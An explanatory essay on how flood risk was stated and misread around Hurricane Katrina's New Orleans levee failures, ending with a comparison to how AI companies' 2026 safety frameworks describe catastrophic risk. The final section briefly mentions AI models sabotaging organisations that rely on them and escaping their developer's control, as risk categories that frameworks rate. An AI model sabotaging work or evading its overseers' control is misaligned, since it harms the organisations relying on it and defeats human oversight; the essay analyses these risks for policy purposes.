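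The Independent Levee Investigation Team estimated that, in the main part of the city, the three drainage canal breaches supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the water that flowed in, and breaches on the west bank of the Industrial Canal supplied 10 to 20 per cent. Some of the difference from IPET's 66 per cent is probably because IPET's total includes rain. Without the rain, IPET's breach share rises to about 84 per cent. The two estimates still do not match exactly, because IPET's share includes the west bank breaches.

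When IPET released its draft report in June 2006, the Los Angeles Times' *Army Corps Admits Design Flaws in New Orleans Levees* attributed 65 per cent of the water across the whole New Orleans area to the four I-wall failures alone. That cannot be right if the later estimates are correct, because in those estimates all the breaches in both basins, including those due to overtopping, account for only about 64 per cent of the water. The newspaper's figure probably applies to the main part of the city, or to breaches in general.

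The three drainage canal breaches let in at most 69,000 acre-feet, or 13 per cent of the water in the two basins combined. That share understates the harm they did, because much of the other water covered swamp, while the water from the canals flooded the centre of a large city. The Berkeley-led team called the breaches the most damaging failures of the event.

### What the Corps told the public in September 2006

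General Strock accepted responsibility on the Corps' behalf when the draft report came out in June. By then the public knew that the I-walls had failed under less than the load they were designed to withstand.

In September, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Levee Breaches during Hurricane Katrina* (2006) gave the public a different account. It counted 46 cases of overtopping and four breaches "attributed to forces exceeding design criteria". IPET also counted four, but called them foundation design failures.

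Most readers would take the wording to mean that the storm was too strong, which was not true at the drainage canals. The wording is accurate in a narrow sense, because water in the gap pushed on the wall with a force that the designers had left out of their calculations. Further down the same page, in a set of questions and answers that someone reading only the opening statement would have missed, the Corps did describe how the canal walls split from the levees and acknowledged a "foundation failure" at the Industrial Canal.

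Two years later, the civil engineers' panel objected to a similar phrase in IPET's draft final report, which described the canal designs as inadequate for a "complex and challenging environment". The panel said that engineers are routinely expected to design for such conditions, and the National Research Council's committee agreed.

### A long chain of walls

So far the formula has treated a levee as a single object. New Orleans had about 350 miles of levees and floodwalls, and a neighbourhood floods if any part of the ring around it gives way. If the stretches of a ring fail independently, and stretch i has a probability p_i of failing at a certain water level, then

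chance that the ring fails = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each stretch has a 99 per cent chance of holding at high water, an inspector could reasonably judge any one of them sound. But a ring of 22 such stretches has about a 20 per cent chance of failing somewhere, the same as the breach probability in the invented example. With 100 stretches, the chance is 63 per cent.

Real stretches are not independent, since neighbouring walls often share the same soil and designer's mistakes. If stretches tend to fail together, the chance that the ring fails is lower than the formula gives, but it can't be lower than the chance that the weakest stretch fails. A breach also protects nearby walls by lowering the water against them. The Independent Levee Investigation Team thought other sections along the drainage canals might have failed if the three breaches had not lowered the water. The number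 of breaches may therefore understate the number of weak walls.

The third drainage canal, the Orleans Canal, had walls that rose 12 to 13 feet above sea level along most of its length. Near its southern end, about 200 feet of wall was missing because two local boards had failed to work together. The levee there rose only about 7 feet above sea level, which limited the whole canal's protection to that height. Water came through the opening until the surge subsided, but the damage was local because the earth beneath held.

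Many other breaches occurred at joints, where an earth levee met a concrete wall or a road or railway crossed the line. Two were where a railway crosses the Industrial Canal, and both places had also failed in Hurricane Betsy forty years earlier. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *External Review Panel Progress* (2006), a letter to General Strock, described the defences as "a joined series of individual pieces" and recommended enough redundancy that the failure of one levee would not mean the loss of everything. A second line of defence makes flooding less likely, because both lines must fail before the area floods. But each line needs to be strong enough to work on its own, which the lower levee in St. Bernard was not.

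A single return period for the whole project could not show how many walls had to hold or which was weakest.

### What a system without breaches would have prevented

Stronger levees and floodwalls would not have kept New Orleans dry, because about 14 inches of rain fell in 24 hours and surge came over some levees that did not break. The Corps modelled what would have happened if no levee or floodwall had failed and the pumps had kept running. Andersen and colleagues report that the city would still have suffered the worst property loss in its history, with about $10 billion in damage to homes, businesses and public buildings, compared with the actual figure of about $21 billion. Just over a third of the deaths would still have occurred.

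This is a serious objection to blaming the whole disaster on bad engineering. If anything, the model's assumptions favoured the original design. One was that overtopped levees would survive, but the plans included no armour to ensure this. Another was that the pumps would work, although the city had designed most of its pump stations for a storm with about nine inches of rain, not to remove water that came over the levees. St. Bernard would probably have flooded severely even if the 1960s plans had been followed faithfully, which is consistent with Woolley and Shabman's doubts about what full-height levees could have done.

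The objection is much weaker for the centre of the city. General Strock's explanation, that Katrina was worse than the design storm, fits the eastern levees reasonably well but not the drainage canals, where the surge stayed below the design level. If the canal walls had performed as designed, they would have kept out most of the water that entered there.

The Independent Levee Investigation Team also questioned whether the intended standard was safe enough. It estimated that the design surge levels, combined with the factors of safety, allowed 100 to 1,000 times as much risk as American engineers generally accept for dams upstream of similar numbers of people.

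### Estimating the chance of flooding directly

IPET then estimated how often different parts of New Orleans would flood, accounting for possible breaches as well as the height of the water. One result, useful to anyone deciding whether to rebuild a house, was that without pumping, most of the area had at least a 1 per cent chance each year of flooding more than four feet deep.

The National Research Council's committee praised the method but complained that IPET had scattered its main results through a report of roughly 7,500 pages and explained little about what they meant for residents. It also wanted IPET to be more open about the model's limits, especially where the team had extrapolated from sparse soil data.

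The Corps said in 2006 that it would stop using the Standard Project Hurricane. It then worked towards 100-year protection for the city, another exceedance standard, although IPET's summary called that standard "far too risky" for the economy.

### The Dutch standards since 2017

Until 2017, the Netherlands' legal flood standards, which grew out of the response to the North Sea flood of 1953, were exceedance probabilities. A dike had to safely withstand a water level with a stated chance of being exceeded each year. That chance was 1 in 10,000 for the densely populated coast of Holland and 1 in 250 along parts of the river Meuse. Dutch engineers did check dikes for other kinds of failure, but the probability in the law referred only to the water level.

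Since 1 January 2017 the standard has been a flooding probability, a limit on the yearly chance that a stretch of dike, called a segment, stops holding back water and the resulting flood causes deaths or substantial economic damage. The limit covers overtopping, sliding and seepage together. It applies to the whole segment, so a long segment with many possible weak points must be stronger at each point than a short one.

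Each segment has a signalling value and a legal maximum, which is usually about three times as high. When a segment's flooding probability rises above the signalling value, the authorities must begin preparing to strengthen it, which can take many years. Signalling values mostly run from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 a year, and maximum values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 30,000. The segment by the Borssele nuclear power station has a much stricter standard of 1 in 1,000,000. The country's main flood defences are due to meet the standards by 2050. The invented levee described earlier, with its 1-in-71 chance of flooding, would fail even the loosest of these standards.

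The government derived these values from the consequences of a flood. It began with a minimum level of safety for everyone: nobody living behind the main defences should have more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. The highest flooding probability that meets this condition is

maximum flooding probability = 0.00001 / (chance of dying if present × share of people not evacuated)

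Suppose a flood would kill 2 per cent of the people still in an area and half the residents could leave in time. The limit is then 0.00001 / (0.02 × 0.5) = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 a year. The dike has to be safer where water would rise faster or roads are worse.

The government also compared costs and benefits. Strengthening a dike is worthwhile until the next improvement would cost more than the damage and deaths it would be expected to prevent, so areas with more people and property justify stricter standards. The stricter of the two results usually set the standard, rounded to one of a few fixed values. Officials tightened it further in some places where a single flood might kill a great many people or damage vital infrastructure.

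A flooding probability is closer to what residents need to know, but it is harder to establish than the frequency of a water level. No one can observe a dike long enough to confirm that it fails once in 30,000 years. Engineers have to calculate this probability from models of the water and the ground, and they can only estimate the soil conditions between boreholes.

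## How the figures were told to the public and how people read them

When Katrina struck, the Army Corps of Engineers had a return period for a storm but could not have told a New Orleans resident how likely their house was to flood. In the first days of September 2005, the Corps' commander used the storm figure to explain why the city was under water.

### General Strock's 99.5 per cent

On Friday 2 September, four days after landfall, General Strock briefed reporters at the Pentagon. That evening, on the public television programme The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, Margaret Warner asked him to explain his remark that the levees were never meant for a storm of this size. He answered that the Corps had designed for "a two- to three-hundred year event" (PBS transcript, *Newsmaker*). He expressed this as "a 99.5 percent chance that that event will not happen" and a 0.5 per cent chance that it would,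 and said that unfortunately the 0.5 per cent had come up.

Strock's figure of 99.5 per cent is the chance of getting through a single year without a 200-year storm, but he left out the words "in any year". Congress had authorised the project 40 years earlier. The chance of getting through 40 years without such a storm is 0.995 to the power of 40, or about 82 per cent, which leaves an 18 per cent chance of at least one. For a 99.5 per cent chance of getting through 40 years without a storm that reached the design level, the Corps would have had to design for a storm expected about once in 8,000 years.

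He also left out the uncertainty. The chance of no 300-year storm in a given year is 99.67 per cent, so 99.5 fits only the lower end of his range. The decimal point makes the figure sound as if it had been measured, although the Corps had derived it from a few dozen hurricanes and had known for years that it was out of date.

The figures also leave out the condition of the walls. The owner of the hypothetical levee described earlier could advertise 99.5 per cent, although the chance of a year without a flood was 98.6 per cent. The two figures look almost the same, but the first implies a 0.5 per cent risk and the second a 1.4 per cent risk, nearly three times as much.

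Reporters recorded other versions of the remark. Serrano and Gaouette (2005), in *Despite Warnings, Washington Failed to Fund Levee Projects*, quote Strock on the level of protection the government had paid for, "99.5% of the time this would work." Voice of America's *General Predicts Weeks to Drain Floodwaters from New Orleans* quotes him as saying, "We had an assurance that 99.5 percent, this would be OK," but does not name the occasion.

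On television, the 99.5 per cent was the chance that a storm would not come. In the other two quotations, it became the chance that the levees would work, a claim the return period could not support. The phrase "of the time" adds to the error, because even a city without levees would be dry on most days, when there is no hurricane. The levees should be judged by how often they hold in a storm that could flood the city.

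Strock was speaking during an emergency, before the investigations had begun, and it would be unfair to make too much of one phrase. A day earlier Al Naomi, the Corps' senior project manager in New Orleans, had told reporters that the stretches of wall that broke had been "in excellent condition", according to ENR. Still, a city behind a levee can flood for at least two reasons, an unusually severe storm or a weak levee. Strock had a number only for the storm, and he spoke as if the flood proved that the rare storm had arrived. But the storm was not that severe at the drainage canals, where the water stayed below the design level.

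His account had changed by June 2006, when he accepted responsibility for what he called "a catastrophic failure", as The Washington Times (2006) reported.

### One number for two storms

The 200-to-300-year figure was for the design storm. If Katrina was worse than the design storm, as Strock said, then a storm like Katrina should have been rarer. Yet within days the same figure was being used for Katrina. Voice of America reported him saying that a storm of Katrina's magnitude could be expected in such a place only once in 200 years. McClatchy Newspapers' *Army Corps leery of levees all along* quotes him calling a category 4 or 5 hurricane at New Orleans a "200- to 300-year event" to defend the Corps' decision not to move money from other projects to the city's levees.

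Joseph Suhayda, a Louisiana State University engineer who had worked part-time in the Corps' New Orleans office, asked McClatchy's reporter, "How does that make any sense?" The article does not give his reasons, but one good reason would be that Camille, a stronger storm than the planners had thought possible in 1962, had sideswiped New Orleans only 36 years earlier.

The area the figure applied to changed in the retelling, as did the description of the storm. In *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the design storm as one assumed to strike "the Louisiana coast" every 200 to 300 years. The Weather Bureau's original estimate of 1 in 200 was for the New Orleans area alone, and its estimate for the longer stretch of Gulf coast around the city was 1 in 100. A reader of the report would therefore think such storms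 were rarer than the Weather Bureau had estimated.

### Why "Category 3" was a poor translation

Few people know what a Standard Project Hurricane is, so the Corps translated it into the categories that television forecasters use. Strock told Warner that the design "would equate to a Category 3". Official accounts often added "fast-moving". Even the Independent Levee Investigation Team, which otherwise criticized the Corps harshly, used that version.

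The Saffir-Simpson scale runs from 1 to 5 and ranks hurricanes by their maximum sustained winds. It dates from 1969, after the Corps had chosen its design storm. *A Failure of Initiative* includes a comparison by the Government Accountability Office, which used an older form of the scale that also listed typical pressures and surges:

| | Standard Project Hurricane | Closest category | Range for that category |
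|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 100 mph | 2 | 96–110 mph |
| Storm surge | 11.2–13 feet | 3 | 9–12 feet |
| Central pressure | 27.6 inches | 4 | 27.17–27.88 inches |

The choice of category 3 had some basis, since it is the middle of the three answers and matches the surge, which is what a levee has to hold back. The wind comparison also slightly understates the design storm's strength. The Corps averaged wind over five minutes, while the scale averages it over one minute, which gives a higher number for the same storm. Averaged over one minute, the design wind would be somewhat above 100 miles per hour, closer to the category 3 threshold of 111.

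Residents cannot work out from a storm's category how high the water will come, because that depends on the storm's track, size and speed and the shape of the coast. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) put Katrina's winds at landfall at up to 127 miles per hour, which is within category 3, and its surge at up to 30 feet, which is far above the range for that category. Strock told a House subcommittee on 28 September that the system was designed for a category 3 storm and that Katrina was a category 4 when it crossed the coast, according to ENR's *Corps Says Restoring Levees to Pre-Katrina Strength Would Cost $1.6 Billion*. If the GAO's wind speed is right, Katrina was a category 3 storm at landfall, the category the levees were supposed to withstand.

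The term "fast-moving" matters because a slow storm has longer to push water towards the city. But the same comparison lists the design storm's average forward speed as 6 knots (about 7 miles per hour), which is slow for a hurricane. The House report doesn't explain the mismatch.

In 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sponsored Hurricane Pam, an exercise in which officials rehearsed their response to an imaginary storm hitting New Orleans. Ivor van Heerden of Louisiana State University, who helped model the storm, described it as a slow-moving category 3 hurricane, "something that could quite easily happen", that the designers had set up to flood the whole city. The Corps described its levees as able to withstand a category 3 hurricane, but emergency planners already knew that a slow one could flood the city.

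Strock's two descriptions were also hard to reconcile. He told Warner that the levees had "endured a number of Category 3's and similar type events". If a category 3 hurricane were the same as a 200-to-300-year event, the city should not have seen several in 40 years. Both descriptions can be true only because the category applies to a storm wherever it goes, while the return period applies to a severe storm on a damaging track near New Orleans. A listener who took them as two names for one threshold would conclude that the levees had already withstood several storms at that threshold.

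### Who believed the levees were safe

The evidence is mixed on whether people in New Orleans mistook a 1-in-200 figure for a guarantee, and it differs from group to group.

McClatchy reported that the Corps' engineers had known for years that the levees could withstand no more than a weak category 3 hurricane. In a 1982 memorandum that Woolley and Shabman reproduce, the District's chief of engineering expressed deep concern at "the residual threat to the area after 17 years of work". In August 2000 the Corps produced a plan for draining New Orleans after a flood. In one of its scenarios, water flowed over all the levees, causing severe erosion and perhaps complete breaches, and probably flooded and badly damaged every pumping station.

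The engineers did trust the walls to hold when water was below the design level. In their drainage plan, breaches follow overtopping. A Corps spokeswoman told Serrano and Gaouette that there had never been a plan to reinforce the two canals where walls gave way, which the reporters took as a sign that the government expected the walls to hold. Years later, Strock wrote in *Personal Reflections* that accepted design practice "didn't anticipate the failure mechanism" in the canal walls. His account is generous, since the Corps' own field tests had pointed to the gap that opened beside the wall, but it suggests that the confidence was sincere.

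The evidence about local officials is mixed. Members of the levee boards, the local bodies that shared the cost and maintained the finished levees, had plenty of reason to worry. In 1980 the president of the Orleans board wrote to the Corps that new surge forecasts from the National Weather Service were frightening and that protection should not wait. But Woolley and Shabman think some local sponsors may have believed the finished project would withstand a storm like Camille, which it was never designed to do.

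Lambert Boissiere, a former commissioner of the Orleans levee board, told a reporter after Katrina that nobody on the board had felt any urgency because "the corps and our own engineers told us the levees were strong enough". The quotation comes from a newspaper article reposted by the blog Prairie Pundit (2005), in *Levee Board in New Orleans manuevered itself into disaster*. Boissiere had an interest in passing the blame upwards. He said the board trusted what the engineers told it about the levees' strength, and he did not mention return periods.

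In May 2005, three months before the storm, Naomi reminded a meeting of political, business and emergency officials that a category 4 or 5 hurricane was always possible. Walter Brooks, who ran the regional planning commission, told the local newspaper afterwards, "We've learned that we're not as safe as we thought we were." This is the best direct evidence that an informed local official had been overconfident, and it shows that one frank meeting could correct the impression.

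Emergency officials seem to have understood that Katrina could flood the city despite the levees. As the storm approached, Governor Kathleen Blanco warned on television of 15 to 20 feet of water in the city. Mayor Ray Nagin said the surge "most likely will topple our levee system", probably meaning that water would go over the top. They urged people to leave, and most did. Strock counted this in the Corps' favour, telling Warner that the decision makers had "made an informed decision about the level of protection". They knew what size of storm the levees were meant for, but they did not know that some walls would break with the water several feet below the top.

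Views in Congress varied widely. Harry Reid, then the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate, said in May 2004 that he had visited the levees and thought them adequate. Four months later Mary Landrieu, a senator from Louisiana, told the Senate about an emergency worker in New Orleans who had stockpiled several thousand body bags in case of a major flood. For 2005, she and local officials asked for $78 million for flood projects. President Bush proposed $30 million, and Congress approved $36.5 million.

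Legislators might vote for less money because they mistook the return period for a guarantee, or because they understood the odds and preferred to spend elsewhere. Serrano and Gaouette add a third motive, reporting that many in Washington thought the Corps exaggerated the need for its own projects. Budget votes are therefore weak evidence of how anyone read the figure. After the storm, a speaker said in an opening statement to the U.S. Senate (*Senate Hearing 109-526*) that some walls had failed outright, that this "was not anticipated", and that it had roughly doubled the share of the city under water.

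There is little direct evidence of how residents themselves understood the figures. The most useful comes from a November 2004 article by Shirley Laska, a sociologist at the University of New Orleans, who imagined what would have happened if Hurricane Ivan had hit the city that autumn. She cited surveys in which two-thirds of the people who had the means to evacuate but stayed said they felt safe in their homes. As she reported them, the surveys do not distinguish between people who felt safe because of a levee, because their house was solid or because recent storms had missed. They also leave out everyone who had no car or money to leave.

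Some evidence, however, suggests that people in New Orleans knew the city was in danger. The *Times-Picayune*, the city's main newspaper, ran a five-part series on the risk of a hurricane flood in June 2002. *Hurricane Katrina Destroying Lives, Destroying Illusions*, in The Washington Spectator, quotes the series as calling the result of overtopping "apocalyptic". *Scientific American* and *National Geographic* had also covered the subject. People living beside the 17th Street Canal reported water seeping into their yards months before the wall there broke. A *Washington Post* reporter said that those stranded in the city could not understand how a place known to be below sea level and at risk had been left so unprepared, which suggests they were angry about a danger they already knew of.

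None of this shows how many residents had heard of "200-year protection" or what they took it to mean, so it doesn't support the claim that the public read it as an absolute guarantee. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that many people, including officials and engineers, believed the levees would hold in storms up to a certain size and might fail in larger ones. Strock stated this belief most plainly when he told reporters, "We knew that it would protect from a Category 3 hurricane."

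A conditional guarantee like this may help people decide when to leave before the largest storms, as it did in August 2005, and it does not make them complacent about those storms. The danger is in smaller storms, when officials might see no need to evacuate the city. The 17th Street wall broke with the water 5.2 feet below its top, so a weaker hurricane on an unlucky track could have broken it with far more people at home.

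### How people read flood odds

Researchers have since looked more directly at how people understand these figures, though not in New Orleans before Katrina. Bell and Tobin (2007), in *Efficient and Effective?*, gave householders in and around the floodplain at New Braunfels, Texas, four descriptions of the same risk: a 100-year flood, a flood with a 1 per cent chance in any year, a flood with a 26 per cent chance in 30 years, and a map. They found that understanding the uncertainty, worrying about it and seeing a need for protection did not always occur together. A wording can therefore help people understand the odds without persuading them to act.

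For *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees*, Ludy and Kondolf (2012) surveyed residents of a new housing development in Stockton, California, whose situation was closer to that of people in New Orleans. The residents were prosperous and about 70 per cent had a university degree, but they did not understand their risk of flooding. This was partly because, under the National Flood Insurance Program, land behind a levee certified to the 100-year standard no longer counts as part of the 100-year floodplain, so the government does not treat people who buy houses there as needing a warning.

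The survey covers one development and cannot separate the effect of the phrase "100-year" from the effect of the map, but it makes lack of schooling an unlikely explanation. It also points to a problem that better arithmetic would not solve, because a buyer who sees that a house is outside the official floodplain has been given a yes-or-no answer and has no obvious reason to ask about the chance of a larger flood or a broken levee.

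### The levee effect

Flood protection tends to attract building, so a flood does more damage when one comes. Planners call this the levee effect. The idea is usually traced to the geographer Gilbert White, who argued in the 1940s that American flood policy relied too heavily on engineering works.

Suppose a low-lying district floods once in 20 years on average, and each flood does $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year. A new levee cuts the chance of flooding to 1 in 200 a year, and the expected damage falls to $500,000. The land now looks safe, and over the next few decades developers build ten times as much property on it. The expected damage is back to $5 million a year. Floods are now rarer, but each one does $1 billion of damage, which is harder to recover from, and fewer living people will remember the last one.

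The levee may still have been worth building, since a city might reasonably accept the same average loss in exchange for new houses and shops. Not every new house is there because of the levee, as growing cities also spread for other reasons. The problem arises when people move in believing they still have the full reduction in risk that the levee first provided, and don't know about the rare large flood.

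A levee is itself a sign of safety, so the effect does not depend on anyone misreading a number. In a 2018 column that used flu vaccination as its main example, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman argued that every precaution also signals to people that they are safer than before, and may make other precautions seem unnecessary. Sometimes, he argued, a precaution increases people's sense of safety more than their actual safety. For a household behind a levee, the other precautions would be flood insurance, a raised floor and an evacuation plan.

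### The 100-year system and its name

After Katrina, the Corps rebuilt the defences to a standard from flood insurance. In April 2006 FEMA published new advisory flood heights for New Orleans, based on a flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. The Corps then revised its plans to provide what the Government Accountability Office called a "100-year level of protection". Federal, state and local governments spent more than $20 billion over the next decade on about 350 miles of levees, walls and other structures, according to the historian and journalist Sarah Pruitt.

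The label on the city's levees had changed from 200-year to 100-year. Comparing the two figures is meaningless, because the earlier one was based on an outdated set of storms and assumed that the walls had the proper height and strength. A resident could hardly have known that from the labels.

The Corps also tried to publish the risk itself. Its investigators' risk analysis was about six months late by December 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Orleans levee-risk study faulted*. The Corps released it in June 2007, with maps of how deep the water might be in different neighbourhoods. A Corps newsletter, *June 20 2007 R&R Rollout* (2007), presented the model as a way for "leaders, individuals, groups and businesses" to consider the risk when making decisions. A depth on a map is much closer to what a homeowner needs than a storm's return period, because it shows what would happen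 at their address.

A year later, in August 2008, the Associated Press reported in an article carried by Claims Journal that levee safety was dropping off residents' list of top concerns in a University of New Orleans survey. Crime, incompetent leadership and corruption had replaced it. This doesn't show that residents trusted the levees, and the new ranking may have been sensible in a city with a serious crime problem.

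The article itself shows how hard these figures are to handle. It warned readers that "100-year levees" would not stand up to storms for a century, and added that every rebuilt house had a 26 per cent chance of flooding again during a 30-year mortgage. But 26 per cent is the chance of at least one storm above the 100-year level in those 30 years, not the chance that any particular house floods. The reporter was trying to correct a reassuring misreading of the figure, but made the old mistake of treating the chance of a storm as the chance of a flood.

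The Corps also replaced the name Lake Pontchartrain and Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project, used for the old works, with Hurricane and Storm Damage Risk Reduction System for the rebuilt network. The new name implies that some risk is left, whereas "protection" sounds like something a house either has or lacks. In a foreword to Woolley and Shabman's history, Corps leaders committed the agency to sharing information openly with its local partners and the public about residual risk, the risk that remains with the defences in place.

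The new name is longer, and the old word is still in use. In an account written for a general audience, Pruitt describes the improved system as designed "to protect New Orleans" from storms that would cause a 100-year flood. Even readers who learn the official name can't tell from it how much risk remains.

The engineers were more careful about conditions than they had been before 2005. According to ENR's *Katrina Disaster, Risk Study Ends Monumental Work*, their analysis indicated that the finished system should resist both breaches and overtopping in a 1 per cent storm, leaving only rainwater inside. Lewis Link, who directed the work, said it would be "a hell of a system" if it was built as planned and performed as the model assumed, two conditions that the old canal walls had failed to meet.

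The system kept the surge out of the city when Hurricane Ida struck in 2021. But the Corps had already warned the public in 2019 that the levees were settling while the sea rose, and that unless they were raised further they might fall short of the 1 per cent standard as early as 2023. In 1985, by contrast, the District had responded to the same problem by keeping its old benchmarks and return period.

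## What AI companies state about probability in their safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly contain no probabilities. The old label on the New Orleans levees did contain one, although the label was out of date and described only the storm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each issued a new or revised framework between April and July 2026, and none of the four sets a numerical limit on the chance of a disaster.

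What the companies have written about severe risk, in these documents and in related reports, falls into five kinds:

1. Capability thresholds describe something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. They include no probability.
2. Size-of-harm definitions settle how bad an event must be to count, for instance more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
3. Measured rates are test results, such as the share of forbidden questions that a model answers.
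4. Verbal ratings describe a risk as "low" or "very low".
5. Numerical limits on the probability of harm fix how likely a disaster may be before the company must stop or add safeguards.

Only a limit of the fifth kind takes the form of a flood standard, as the illustrative one-in-ten-million limit from Buhl and colleagues does.

### Thresholds without probabilities

OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the second of three tiers when it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches the third when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without a person's help. OpenAI says its cyber tiers incorporate risk estimates, but the published descriptions list only abilities.

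A more capable model makes a disaster more likely if nothing else changes. How much more likely depends on three things that a capability tier doesn't measure: how many people want to cause a disaster, whether they can get past the safeguards, and whether their plans would work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage an organisation that relies on them, and one concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic will consider the research threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. These figures measure the cost and speed of research, not the probability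 of harm.

At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" for safety. For known chemical and biological weapons, the argument should show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not define "significantly". It expects to meet this standard itself, but says it "cannot make guarantees" because attackers keep adapting.

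Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels". To set one, the company identifies the foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. Lower "tracked" levels cover significant but not severe harm. The company also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, so that a model does not pass a critical level unnoticed between assessments.

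Google DeepMind treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of these levels, because such a model should lack the abilities to contribute much to a severe event. This is sensible if the levels are set correctly and the tests find everything the model can do. But outsiders get a yes-or-no answer, as house buyers in Stockton did from the floodplain map.

Once a model reaches a level, the company has to decide whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, and at a critical level it also needs a safety case. Google DeepMind says the decision may depend on how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted misuse, and what other companies' models can already do. If a rival's public model is equally capable and poorly guarded, releasing another adds little risk. This reasoning may hold for each release, but it lets the acceptable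 risk rise as the industry's weakest safeguards get weaker. The Dutch limit on a person's chance of dying in a flood does not rise when a neighbouring dike is in poor repair.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", since the science is still developing.

### How large a catastrophe has to be

The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. xAI (2025) quoted the law's definition of catastrophic risk in a framework last updated that December. The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon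 of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI uses the same two figures but counts only deaths, not serious injuries. Katrina exceeded this minimum about thirtyfold on either measure. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which the company still calls the foundation of its approach, may define catastrophic risk in yet another way.

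Anthropic uses "catastrophic" only for much larger events, such as those that threaten human existence or destabilise global systems, and deals with California's definition in separate documents. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. Google DeepMind writes of "severe" and "significant" harm without quantifying either.

The same word can therefore cover anything from an incident with 51 deaths to a pandemic. Smaller disasters are usually more common than larger ones, so a company could truthfully call the risk of a global catastrophe very low while expecting a much higher chance of an incident that kills 60 people. Comparing two companies' ratings without checking their definitions is like comparing return periods without checking that they refer to the same water height.

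### Probability estimates that OpenAI does not publish

OpenAI says in its May framework that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. Its method for the fourth risk in the framework, harmful manipulation, is at an early stage. The framework includes none of these estimates and no figure above which OpenAI would consider a risk unacceptable. The document is a public summary of the safety and security framework that OpenAI maintains under European rules, so the company may have unpublished figures.

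OpenAI does explain how it deals with doubt about its tests. A capability test shows what the testers managed to get a model to do in the time they had. Users may later get more out of the same model with better prompts or with scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. OpenAI therefore treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities. The District's planners, by contrast, treated the Probable Maximum Hurricane as an upper bound until Camille exceeded it.

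A lower bound on a model's ability cannot by itself show that the model is safe, because the true ability could be anywhere above the bound. OpenAI therefore uses a safety margin. In some cases it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is cautious, but the framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be before it considers a threshold ruled out, so an outsider cannot check the margin. Levee freeboard was specified in feet, and an inspector with a correct benchmark could measure it. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that may signal a new tier, but it makes the final decision by a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

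OpenAI also commits to writing down why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that reasoning. For models covered by the European Union's AI Act, it will update its report if it has reason to believe that something has seriously weakened the case for accepting the risk, such as further training that made the model more capable. It will check every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, a routine the Corps did not have for the levees. It may skip an update if a model's abilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

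OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases cover training, before anyone outside the company can use a model. The company still regards a full safety case as a distant goal, so an exact probability of disaster based on one would be hard to defend for now.

### What Anthropic means by "low" and "very low"

Anthropic gives its verbal ratings in separate risk reports, which its policy requires every three to six months. On its website, Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, the first under the current policy, contains words instead of numbers:

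| Threat | Overall rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The summary gives no percentages for these ratings, and the policy contains no scale for them. The ratings also have no time period, so "very low" could describe a 1 per cent chance per year or a 1 per cent chance over the life of a model, which are different risks.

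In its discussion of sabotage, Anthropic explains likelihood with two hypothetical cases. If models could not reliably do complex technical work and people heavily reviewed what they did, it would consider serious sabotage very unlikely. If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it would consider such sabotage "highly plausible", and more or less likely depending on the models' goals and how closely they were monitored. These cases are useful because they show which facts would change the rating, which the phrase "200-year protection" does not. But they don't show whether "very low" is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million.

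In the same discussion, Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, such as a proportional increase of 50 per cent or more. The importance of such an increase depends on the original likelihood, which the passage does not give. A 50 per cent increase would raise a chance of 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, and a chance of 1 in 10 to 1.5 in 10.

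Anthropic also distinguishes the risk its own systems add to everyone else's from the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The second could be much higher. Anthropic discusses both in the body of the report, but the summary table has only one rating for each threat and doesn't label which risk it describes.

As an outside reviewer, METR (2026) examined the report's section on automated research, with access to material that Anthropic had not made public. METR did not think the report adequately supported the "very low" rating. The rating could still be correct, but without a definition of "very low", it is hard to tell how much more evidence it would need.

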